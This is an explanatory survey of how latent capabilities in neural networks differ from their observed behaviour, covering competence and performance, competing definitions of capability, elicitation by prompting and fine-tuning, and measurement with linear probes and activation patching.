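# Latent Capability and Observed Behaviour in Neural Networks, and Why They Separate During Training

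## What the distinction says

A neural network has a *latent capability* when, at a given point in training, it contains what it needs to perform a task but fails the task under ordinary testing. *Observed behaviour* is what the network outputs on a test with a specified prompt (the input), method of choosing an output and scoring rule. Training changes both, sometimes one well before the other.

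Suppose a team saves two copies of a language model, one early in its training and one later, and gives each copy the same two hundred arithmetic problems. Neither copy solves any. The team then rewords the problems, or trains each copy briefly on ten solved examples. The later copy now solves most of the problems, but the early copy still solves none. The first scores didn't show that the later copy already had a latent ability that the early copy lacked.

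Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found this pattern in small image generators. They trained the networks on large red, large blue and small red shapes, then asked for small blue ones, a combination missing from the training images. Until roughly step 6,000, none of the requests they tried produced one. After that, exaggerating the colour in the request worked in every run. The plain request began to work only around step 8,000, and in some runs it never did.

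*Elicitation* brings out a capability that a model already has, while *teaching* is training that gives a model a capability it lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note that a model that needs elicitation and one that needs teaching can start with identical scores. They explain that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to surface a latent capability, whereas adding a missing one takes more of both, in amounts that are easier to predict.

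The distinction guards against two errors that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns about: taking one failure as proof that a capacity is absent, and taking one success as proof that it is present. The early and late copies above illustrate the first error. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the second. It tested models with questions about what stands in front of or behind what, in chains of varying length. The questions came in pairs, so that a model with a firm grasp of the task should get both right. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 98.3% on chains of length 4 and 73.1% on chains of length 1,024. At the longer length, it got both questions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in almost a third. A tester who stopped at short chains would have credited the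 model with a general skill, and one who looked only at average accuracy on long chains would still have overrated it.

### Competence and performance

Linguists made this distinction long before it was applied to neural networks. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". His theory concerned an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or slips. Only such a speaker's performance would directly reflect competence. Real speech contains false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer the underlying rules from imperfect evidence. Asking speakers does not settle what the rules are either, since people can be wrong about what they know of their own language.

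Park and colleagues apply the idea to networks using the example of a bilingual speaker. A woman who uses her first language all day gives an eavesdropper no sign that she has a second, but she answers in the second language when someone addresses her in it. Her neighbour never speaks that language either, but he never learned it, so no way of addressing him will get him to answer in it without lessons.

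*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends removing other possible causes of a failure before attributing it to ignorance, as psychologists learned to do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance.

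The same habit can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone sees a parallel in image-recognition networks of the late 2010s that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. The task was simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so little besides a lack of ability could explain the failure. The result does not carry over to every later network design, but it shows how a failure can become good evidence that an ability is absent.

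"Knowledge" is an awkward word for a machine, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also complain that people who study language models look almost exclusively for success without competence, as when a student cheats, and neglect failure despite competence, as when a student panics.

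A usable definition of capability has to limit how much help their phrase "ideal conditions" allows, because a tester who helps enough can get a right answer out of anything. Unlike the settled grammar of Chomsky's ideal speaker, a network's weights keep changing during training, so any claim that a network has a capability must specify the point in training it refers to.

### The parts of a network and its training

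A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The *weights*, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them, and they hold what it has learned.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that it computes at an intermediate layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer comes the *readout*, also called the unembedding, which stores one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. It gives each token *v* a score, the *logit*, by multiplying the last hidden state *h* with that token's row *w*, number by number, and adding up the results:

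logit of *v* = *h* · *w*(*v*)

A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, with higher logits getting higher probabilities. A logit can rise because the hidden state changed, the row changed, or both did, and the logit alone does not show which.

Training compares those probabilities with the right answer. The usual *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If that probability is one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A *gradient step* calculates which direction each weight should move to lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves all the weights slightly. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training so that they can later test the model as it was at each point.

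Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* trains the base model further, usually on far less data, for example on questions paired with good answers. Image generators such as those of Park and colleagues have different inputs and outputs, but they also have weights, a loss, hidden states and checkpoints.

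### From prompt to score

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to study how models come to express grammatical agreement. The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and could lead a model to predict "is".

The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, mixing in information from earlier words, so the last hidden state at "cabinet" can reflect that the subject was plural. The readout multiplies this hidden state by its row for each token, including "are" and "is", to produce the logits. The tester then either samples a word from the probabilities or compares the logits of the two verbs, and a scoring rule marks the result right or wrong.

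A capability can fail to show at several points on this path, beginning with the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested grammatical agreement in two ways. In one, they prompted the model with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and asked for the number of the better one. In the other, they asked no question and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results. Answering a question about a sentence is a separate task, and a model can fail at it while still following the agreement rule.

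The prompt also affects how much computation goes into an answer. There are many problems with several dependent steps that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve in a single pass through its layers. When prompted to work step by step, the model writes out intermediate results and can build on them. A test that allows the model to write only the final answer prevents this.

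A network may contain both a good solution and a worse one that interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on networks that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. These networks had already formed a general method for adding while memorised answers still worsened their results on unseen sums. Scores on those sums recovered only when further training removed the memorised answers. *Grokking* is the long delay between fitting the training examples and succeeding on new ones.

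The readout can also lag behind the layers beneath it. It starts out untrained too, and its rows may not yet line up with what those layers have learned. He et al. took the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an openly available model. The checkpoint's own readout ranked "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, ranked "are" higher. They found a similar gap over a set of such prompts in the larger Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between the verbs was still at chance.

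Finally, observed behaviour depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model ranks "are" above "is" but ranks "in" above both, as in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall". The model is right under a rule that compares only the two verbs but wrong under one that requires "are" as the top word, even though the model and its logits are the same in both cases.

When answers are longer, the scorer may find no answer to mark. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that 52 of 450 outputs from Qwen models on maths problems contained no usable answer. For DeepSeek models on the same kind of problem, raising the limit on output length removed five execution failures. Those five answers may still have been wrong, but a zero for a missing answer may reflect the length limit more than the model's mathematical ability. Base models are especially likely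 to have this problem because they have not yet been trained to answer in a set format. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a base model that cannot reply in the form a test requires may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

### Later training

Everything so far concerns a model at one checkpoint. Further training, sometimes very little, can close the gap between what the model can do and what it shows. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. So few parameters have little room to store a new skill, so the pretrained weights presumably supplied most of it. Half was the best case, however, and the result doesn't show what the other half required.

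In an experiment in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), researchers took a direction associated with mathematical reasoning from one model's internal activity and mapped it onto a larger base model. With this direction added, and no additional training, the larger model came close to the scores of its fine-tuned version. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), how much fine-tuning raises a base model's score depends on the task, so testers cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount to its score.

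Further training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards may reflect either a new capability or one the model already had. Training can also create a gap between capability and behaviour where there was none. A model that developers have fine-tuned to refuse questions about picking locks may still hold in its weights everything it learned about locks during pretraining, and someone who sees only the refusals cannot tell it from a model that never learned any of it.

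## What it takes for a model to have a capability

If a model refuses every question about picking locks, whether it can explain how to pick one depends on what "can" means. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and under all of them a model has a capability if rewording the question is enough to get right answers reliably. They give different results when the prompt gives the answer away, when the model never attempts the task, and when it uses knowledge it cannot state.

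### The Codex conditions

In 2021, OpenAI researchers studying Codex, a language model that writes computer code, wanted to distinguish bad code caused by a lack of skill from bad code with other causes. They gave Codex programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply disrupted the model, because its training data was full of poor code. They concluded that Codex could write better code than it wrote after buggy examples.

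That conclusion relied on a list of conditions, any one of which was enough to show that a model had a capability:

- Prompt engineering, the search for a prompt that works, gets the model to perform the task.
- Fine-tuning on far less data than the model saw in pretraining gets it to perform the task.
- "Model surgery", a direct change to the network's internals, gets it to perform the task.
- The model can perform another task that requires this one.

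Other techniques also counted if they used capabilities the model already had instead of adding new ones. Park and colleagues' image generators counted as able to make small blue shapes under the first condition once an exaggerated request got them to do so.

None of these conditions is necessary, so a model that meets none of them may still have the capability. The list does not specify how often the model has to succeed. It excludes techniques that add a capability, but it does not explain how to recognise them, which is the hard part. Even a prompt can supply what the model lacks if the prompt contains the answer.

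### Reliable success in some conditions

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, describes a stricter definition. They call it orthodox and believe most machine-learning researchers use it. Under this definition, a model can do X if it reliably does X across a range of test questions in some set of background conditions.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, that is, with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. Everything a tester adds to use that function is part of the background conditions, including the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the wording of the prompt, the method of sampling an answer, and any filter on the output. For example, a pair of numbers to add is a *query*, and turning it into "What is 23 + 34?" is a choice of background conditions. A model's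 scores can therefore rise and fall with the prompt while its capabilities stay the same.

Reliability matters because a model can give a right answer by chance. A hypothetical model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it can produce any text. With 50,000 tokens to choose from and an answer one token long, it will answer "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" about once in 50,000 attempts. Nobody would conclude from this that UNIFORM can add. A tester who asks several questions is very unlikely to be fooled, since the chance of ten right answers in a row is about one in 10⁴⁷. But such a run is possible, and it would look just like the record of a model that can add.

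A model can meet the orthodox definition of a capability it lacks, and not by luck, if the prompt supplies the answer. Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model that follows instructions answers correctly without adding anything. One right answer isn't reliable success, but a tester could write a template that computes each sum beforehand and inserts the result into the instruction. The model would then get every sum right, so the orthodox definition implies that any model that can copy a number can add.

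Success can also be accidental when nobody has rigged the prompt. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. BERT, a language model from 2018, similarly scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

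### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin borrow the old idea that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X.

Like the orthodox definition, this one requires success under only *some* set of conditions, so a model can have a capability even if it fails when given a bad prompt. Both definitions also require success to be reliable, so a single lucky answer is not enough. The new part is the "whenever" clause, which excludes from consideration any output, right or wrong, that came about in some other way. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for meeting this clause, without implying that the model has a will or an intention.

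One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task makes two kinds of change to the input. Relevant changes alter the query and should change the output accordingly, while irrelevant changes leave the query the same and should not affect the output. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and it should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

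The model told to output 57 fails the first half of the test because it still answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to output 57, but it fails the second half because it will probably output something else if the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". UNIFORM fails that half too. The tester can also check directly whether a model is just repeating the number it was told to output, by changing that number to 61 and seeing whether the answer changes to 61.

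A model can pass the test with wrong answers. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34, however the question is worded, and 57 to 24 + 34, it is adding, but incorrectly. The change to the numbers must also change their sum. A model that adds perfectly would give the same answer to 23 + 34 and 24 + 33, and so would seem to fail.

Under the conditional definition of capability, a tester runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts at the task, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a model declines to answer 60 of 100 sums and gets the other 40 right, its success rate in those conditions is 40% by the orthodox definition and 100% by the conditional one. The conditional definition doesn't treat missing answers as failures, but it is stricter about right answers because it excludes any that don't count as attempts.

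The drawback of this leniency is that little evidence remains to judge by when the test discards nearly everything. If it discards everything, as it should with UNIFORM, then the claim that the model succeeds whenever it tries is true only because the model never tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts, but they set no minimum.

The test also cannot separate two capabilities that always lead to the same outputs, because it looks only at behaviour. It needs changes to the input that don't matter to the task, and some tasks, such as translation, have none, because any change to the input changes what the model has to translate. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a question may not know how much to reword it to avoid the memorised version. More than one explanation may fit the same outputs, and choosing between them may require looking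 inside the model and intervening on what it represents.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the conditional definition, but the field has not settled on it. According to *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), some evaluators use "capability" to mean only an average score, while others estimate which of several specific skills a model has mastered, and their results are not directly comparable.

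### A model that never tries

Fine-tuning a model to refuse is a problem for the conditional definition. Harding and Sharadin think such training usually makes attempts rarer without making them less successful, since clever prompts still get harmful answers out of refusing models and a little more fine-tuning undoes the refusals. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt an explanation of lock-picking. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, but it may still meet the conditional definition because it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

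To a user, a perfect filter on a model's outputs would look the same as refusals that come from training, but the filter is easier to classify. It is a background condition, so the model keeps the capability, and only the combination of model and filter lacks it. Trained refusals are in the weights, and no change of conditions removes them.

The same problem affects accounts of human ability, where philosophers call it the Lehrer–Chisholm objection. Someone with a paralysing fear of spiders might well pick one up if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try. Mandelkern and colleagues propose one repair, which requires that some action be available to the person such that she would succeed if she tried that action. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The perfect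 refuser would then lack the capability. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that Mandelkern and colleagues' account does not escape the objection.

The three definitions compare as follows:

| Case | Codex conditions | Orthodox definition | Conditional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens happen to form a right answer | Unclear, as no success rate is set | No, short of extreme luck | No, if the model must try at least sometimes |
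| The prompt contains the answer | No, if the prompt adds the capability | Yes | No |
| The usual prompt gets a refusal, an unusual one reliably gets right answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every prompt gets a refusal, but brief fine-tuning restores right answers | Yes | No | Disputed |
| The model uses knowledge that it cannot output | Yes, if another task requires it | No | No, unless internal activity can count as success |

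### Whether models can fall short of their competence

All three definitions assume that a model can fail at something it is able to do. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir denied that language models ever fail in this way, as people do. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) restates his argument. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", more so with each added layer of nesting, but given more time they often work them out. This suggests that they know the grammar but run short of working memory. The linguists see no reason to think that extra time or memory would change a language model's answer. When Katzir told GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to think longer about such a sentence, it repeated its confused answer. If the linguists are right, a model's behaviour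 reflects its competence directly, and a wrong answer means that the competence is faulty.

Later experiments contradict the claim about extra time. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 13 models on nested sentences, asking, for example, whom the student liked in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". It compared their answers with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised accuracy from 25% to 86% for DeepSeek-7B and by 35 percentage points for Qwen-1.7B. Users cannot turn thinking off in OpenAI's models, so the paper compared those at low and high effort, and o3 and GPT-5 scored 98% at both.

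However, thinking does more than give a model extra time. It lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on nested sentences by 27 points and made DeepSeek-7B worse on all six of the other sentence types. Millière and Rathkopf describe a cleaner case, an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before it outputs anything. One question was about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and prompt, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks" after a few rounds of computation, but a lower one after more rounds.

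Unequal test conditions can also make a model look less competent than it is. Millière and Rathkopf recount how Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at grammatical agreement in nested sentences. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the task. With a few examples in the prompt, models matched or outperformed the people, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

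Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, partly agrees with Katzir. An unfair test can lead researchers to underestimate a model, but Millière does not consider this quite the same as the gap between competence and performance that linguists find in people. He sees closer parallels inside the network, as when several internal solutions compete to determine the output. He also suspects a double standard when researchers dismiss people's mistakes as slips but count a model's mistakes against its competence. Katzir may be right that models have no counterpart to human working-memory limits in language, but not every failure is a failure of competence, because some disappear when the same weights get more computation or a fairer test.

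### Misreading failures and successes

Millière and Rathkopf name two opposite mistakes. *Auxiliary oversight* means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means refusing to credit a success because the model used a method that people don't.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks a capability or fails for some other reason. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the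 part of the system that caused the failure is also involved when the system succeeds. If a model solves ordinary letter puzzles without counting, its poor counting is weak evidence about its grasp of analogy.

Harding and Sharadin argue that whether a model's successes show a capability depends on how general its method is. A model that has learned a general way of adding is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way, but a model that looks up each sum in a stored table is not, because it has no answer for sums outside the table. They make an exception when the memorised set is complete. If someone had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that they could spot forgeries. Similarly, a model that stored the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers could have the capability to add two-digit numbers, but not the capability to add numbers in general.

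### How much training is too much

One objection to using fine-tuning as a test of capability is that, with enough of it, almost any network could learn almost anything. The Codex condition requires far less data than pretraining, but that can still be a lot of data. LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the models in Ziv and colleagues' study, was pretrained on about nine trillion tokens. A thousandth of that is nine billion, and they estimate that a child would need 730 years to hear eight billion. A model could learn a great deal that it didn't already know from that much text.

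Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning produces a different model. They consider fine-tuning a model to be the same kind of process as training a new one that starts from the old one's weights, so they attribute a success after fine-tuning to the new model. The success can still be indirect evidence about the old model if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computing power fine-tuning requires could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

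This makes having a capability a matter of degree, but it doesn't settle where elicitation ends and teaching begins. Donoway and colleagues try to draw that line by measuring how much information the training supplies. Comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training is useful even without an exact line. If two copies train on the same ten arithmetic problems and only the later one improves, the difference must come from what that copy had already learned.

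### Knowledge that does not reach the output

The last Codex condition covers a model that can do a task only as part of another one. Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers correctly but fails when asked to add single digits. Adding three-digit numbers normally involves adding single digits, so under this condition the model is capable of single-digit addition too.

The word "normally" is the weak point, because a tester cannot tell from outputs alone whether the model solves the larger task by way of the smaller one. The model may use a different method, or one in which adding single digits is so mixed with other steps that the network never does it separately. If the smaller task were easy to separate, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning should get the model to perform it, and the last condition would be redundant.

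If a model is tested only on its answers, the orthodox and conditional definitions may both exclude a capability that it has. People act on knowledge that they cannot put into words, and part of a network might likewise work something out and use it in planning without being connected to the part that produces answers. Prompting and fine-tuning might then both fail to bring that knowledge out in the model's answers.

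Harding and Sharadin allow testers to define success by what happens inside the model. Testers would then be claiming that the model represents a fact or carries out a computation, not that it can answer a question. Finding the information inside the model is not enough to support that claim because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, researchers can decode information that contributes little to what a network does. Testers would also have to alter the information and check that performance on the larger task changes as a result.

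### Things a model can do but doesn't

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, reports that three models could give examples of problems being solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or other events without a traceable cause, but never used such solutions in the stories and advice tested. For each of ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote five stories and gave practical advice five times. None of the 300 outputs contained such a solution. When Shigemura asked outright for examples, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials.

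The models can come up with such solutions by every definition above. A direct request is about the mildest form of prompt engineering, and 75 successes out of 90 is fairly reliable. The 300 stories and pieces of advice don't count against the models under the conditional definition, because none was an attempt at such a solution. They don't show a latent capability either, because nobody had asked for a miraculous solution and the models hadn't failed at anything they were asked to do.

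The 300 outputs are evidence about *propensity*, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines informally as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that more of a capability consistently improves results, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a storyteller who never uses coincidence may be as limited as one who always uses it.

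The study is weak evidence even of propensity. Shigemura classified all the outputs alone and counted doubtful cases as having a cause, so a spell that worked by the rules of its story could have passed as an ordinary solution. The 300 outputs came from only twenty combinations of scenario and format. The direct requests, which Shigemura tallied after the fact, asked for examples of miraculous solutions, which is a different task from ending a story with one. Shigemura suggests that training has taught the models to suppress such endings, but did not compare them with base models or earlier checkpoints. The study also has no human stories for comparison, and people might not often resolve a missed deadline with a miracle either.

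## How behaviour and hidden capability are measured

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model can handle grammatical number. They could show that the hidden states after "The keys to the cabinet" contain the information that the subject is plural, that the model's own computation depends on that information, that some input makes the model assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", or that the model produces the right verb in ordinary use. These findings need separate measurements, because a network can hold information that it never uses, and it can use information for one kind of input but not for another. Success in ordinary use does, however, establish that some input works.

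### Reading information from hidden states

To train a linear probe, researchers run many prompts through the model, record the hidden state *h* for each, and label it with the fact they want to read, here "singular" or "plural". Training the probe means finding a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that sort the labelled hidden states as well as possible by this rule:

predict "plural" if *w* · *h* + *b* > 0

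Researchers train a probe to detect particular information in a model's hidden states, keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then score the probe on hidden states from new prompts. Repeating this for successive checkpoints can show when the information appears.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to read what a user's request would require of an AI assistant. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They ran 1,600 requests through each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a separate probe for each property at each layer, chose the best layers on 160 further requests, and tested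 the probes on 920 others.

With Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, the probes got all three properties right for 94.0% of the test requests. When the researchers gave the model the definitions and four solved examples and asked it to classify the requests itself, it got 68.0% right. The probes were right and the model's answer was wrong for 29.6% of requests, while the reverse happened for 3.6%. Across the four models, the gap in accuracy between the probes and the model's own answers ranged from 25 to 38 percentage points.

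Much of this gap probably arises because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while Llama saw four examples. A classifier trained on the words and letter sequences of the same requests, without access to Llama, got 86.0% right. That is 18 points better than Llama's stated answers and eight points worse than the probes. The probes' eight-point lead over this classifier is therefore a better measure of what the hidden states contribute than the full gap.

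The lead was wider on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already gave the number of cables. Llama's probes got 60.5% of the 220 right, while the best classifier without access to a model got 38.6%. The probes were therefore using more than surface wording, though misleading wording still made them much less accurate.

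### Controls for probes

A standard control for a probe is a classifier trained on the input alone, like the one that used only words and letters. Two other controls address different explanations for a probe's success.

A probe with many weights may memorise its training examples. To check, researchers shuffle the labels and train a new probe of the same kind. If the new probe also scores well, the first probe's success on the real labels means little. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version for language that gives each word a random label, since a probe can do well by remembering each word's label.

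The other control is a network with the same architecture as the model but random weights. Even without training, it turns different inputs into different hidden states, and a probe may be able to classify them.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, applied all of these controls in a study of technical drawings. They gave eight pretrained models each drawing as a text list of shapes and measurements. They used one set of probes to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, and another to classify whole drawings as having too few constraints to fix their shape, just enough, or too many. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally, however common it is.

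| | Relation between two shapes | Constraint status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Best classifier on the input alone | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Probes on untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Probes on pretrained networks | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| The pretrained models' own answers | 0.028–0.344 | Not reported |

Pretraining added only about 0.04 to 0.05 to the scores on constraint status. The pretrained networks scored 0.718 to 0.739, well above chance, but the untrained networks already scored 0.676 to 0.690. Pretraining added much more on relations, 0.17 to 0.22. Memorisation doesn't explain the relation scores, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored at least 0.55 lower.

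The numbers in the prompt determine the relation between two shapes. A non-linear classifier given only those numbers could identify the relation about as well as the probes could from hidden states, but a linear classifier given the same numbers scored only 0.372. Pretraining had put information already in the prompt into a form that a linear probe could read.

When Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the relation, the models did far worse than the probes. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias towards particular labels raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so this bias explains only part of the failure. Light fine-tuning on 400 examples closed most of the gap in the three models that received it, but it may also have changed their hidden states.

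### What a successful probe says about the representation

A network has a *linear representation* of a fact if the fact corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation, although people often treat a successful probe as evidence of one. They use a demanding definition, under which the facts must account for most of the variation in the hidden states.

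High probe accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has learned something, because a linear probe can also do well on an untrained network that is wide enough. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues scrambled pairs of numbers with fixed random functions and fed the result to untrained networks of different widths. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the original numbers almost perfectly, as it could from trained networks.

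The researchers also reversed the test, predicting the hidden states from the two numbers. In networks 1,024 units wide trained with a penalty on large weights, the two numbers explained over 99% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with about a fifth in untrained networks.

Real image models fell in between. Probes on DINOv3, a model pretrained on unlabelled images, explained 88% of the variation in objects' positions in a scene. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the model's hidden states, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found something similar in speech models. In the top layers of a model tuned to transcribe speech, a probe identified the speaker more often than a simple baseline did, even though the speaker's identity contributed very little to those layers' hidden states.

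A probe can also fail to find information that is there. Networks may store more features than their hidden states have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (*superposition*), and this overlap can make a linear probe fail. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%, because the network had represented the board in those terms all along.

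### Testing whether the model uses the information

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by changing the model's hidden states while it runs and observing the effect on its output. These *latent interventions* include removing a direction that a probe has found, adding one (*steering*), and replacing part of a hidden state with values recorded from another run (*activation patching*).

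To patch the number of a subject, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the hidden state at "keys" in one layer. She then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and, at the same layer, overwrites the hidden state at "key" with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there as usual. She compares the logits of the two verbs:

*D* = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

For the singular prompt, *D* is normally negative. If it turns positive after the patch, something in the saved hidden state made the later layers treat the subject as plural. Repeating the patch at other layers and words shows where the network uses that information.

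Replacing a whole hidden state also copies everything else it encodes about the word, so researchers often replace only the values along one or a few directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, which finds those directions by training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until swapping the values along them between runs changes the answers as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

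A network's hidden states can contain information that the network doesn't use to perform its task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to close strings of nested brackets. To close "([{" correctly, a network has to supply "}", then "]", then ")", so at each step it needs to find the last bracket still open. A probe could estimate from the hidden states how many brackets were open at each point. But on harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probe used didn't reduce accuracy at all.

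The networks relied instead on attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked the single link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. They then used patching to find the step that mattered. In runs with corrupted input, restoring the correct hidden state just before the second layer's attention step corrected none of the answers, while restoring it just after corrected all of them.

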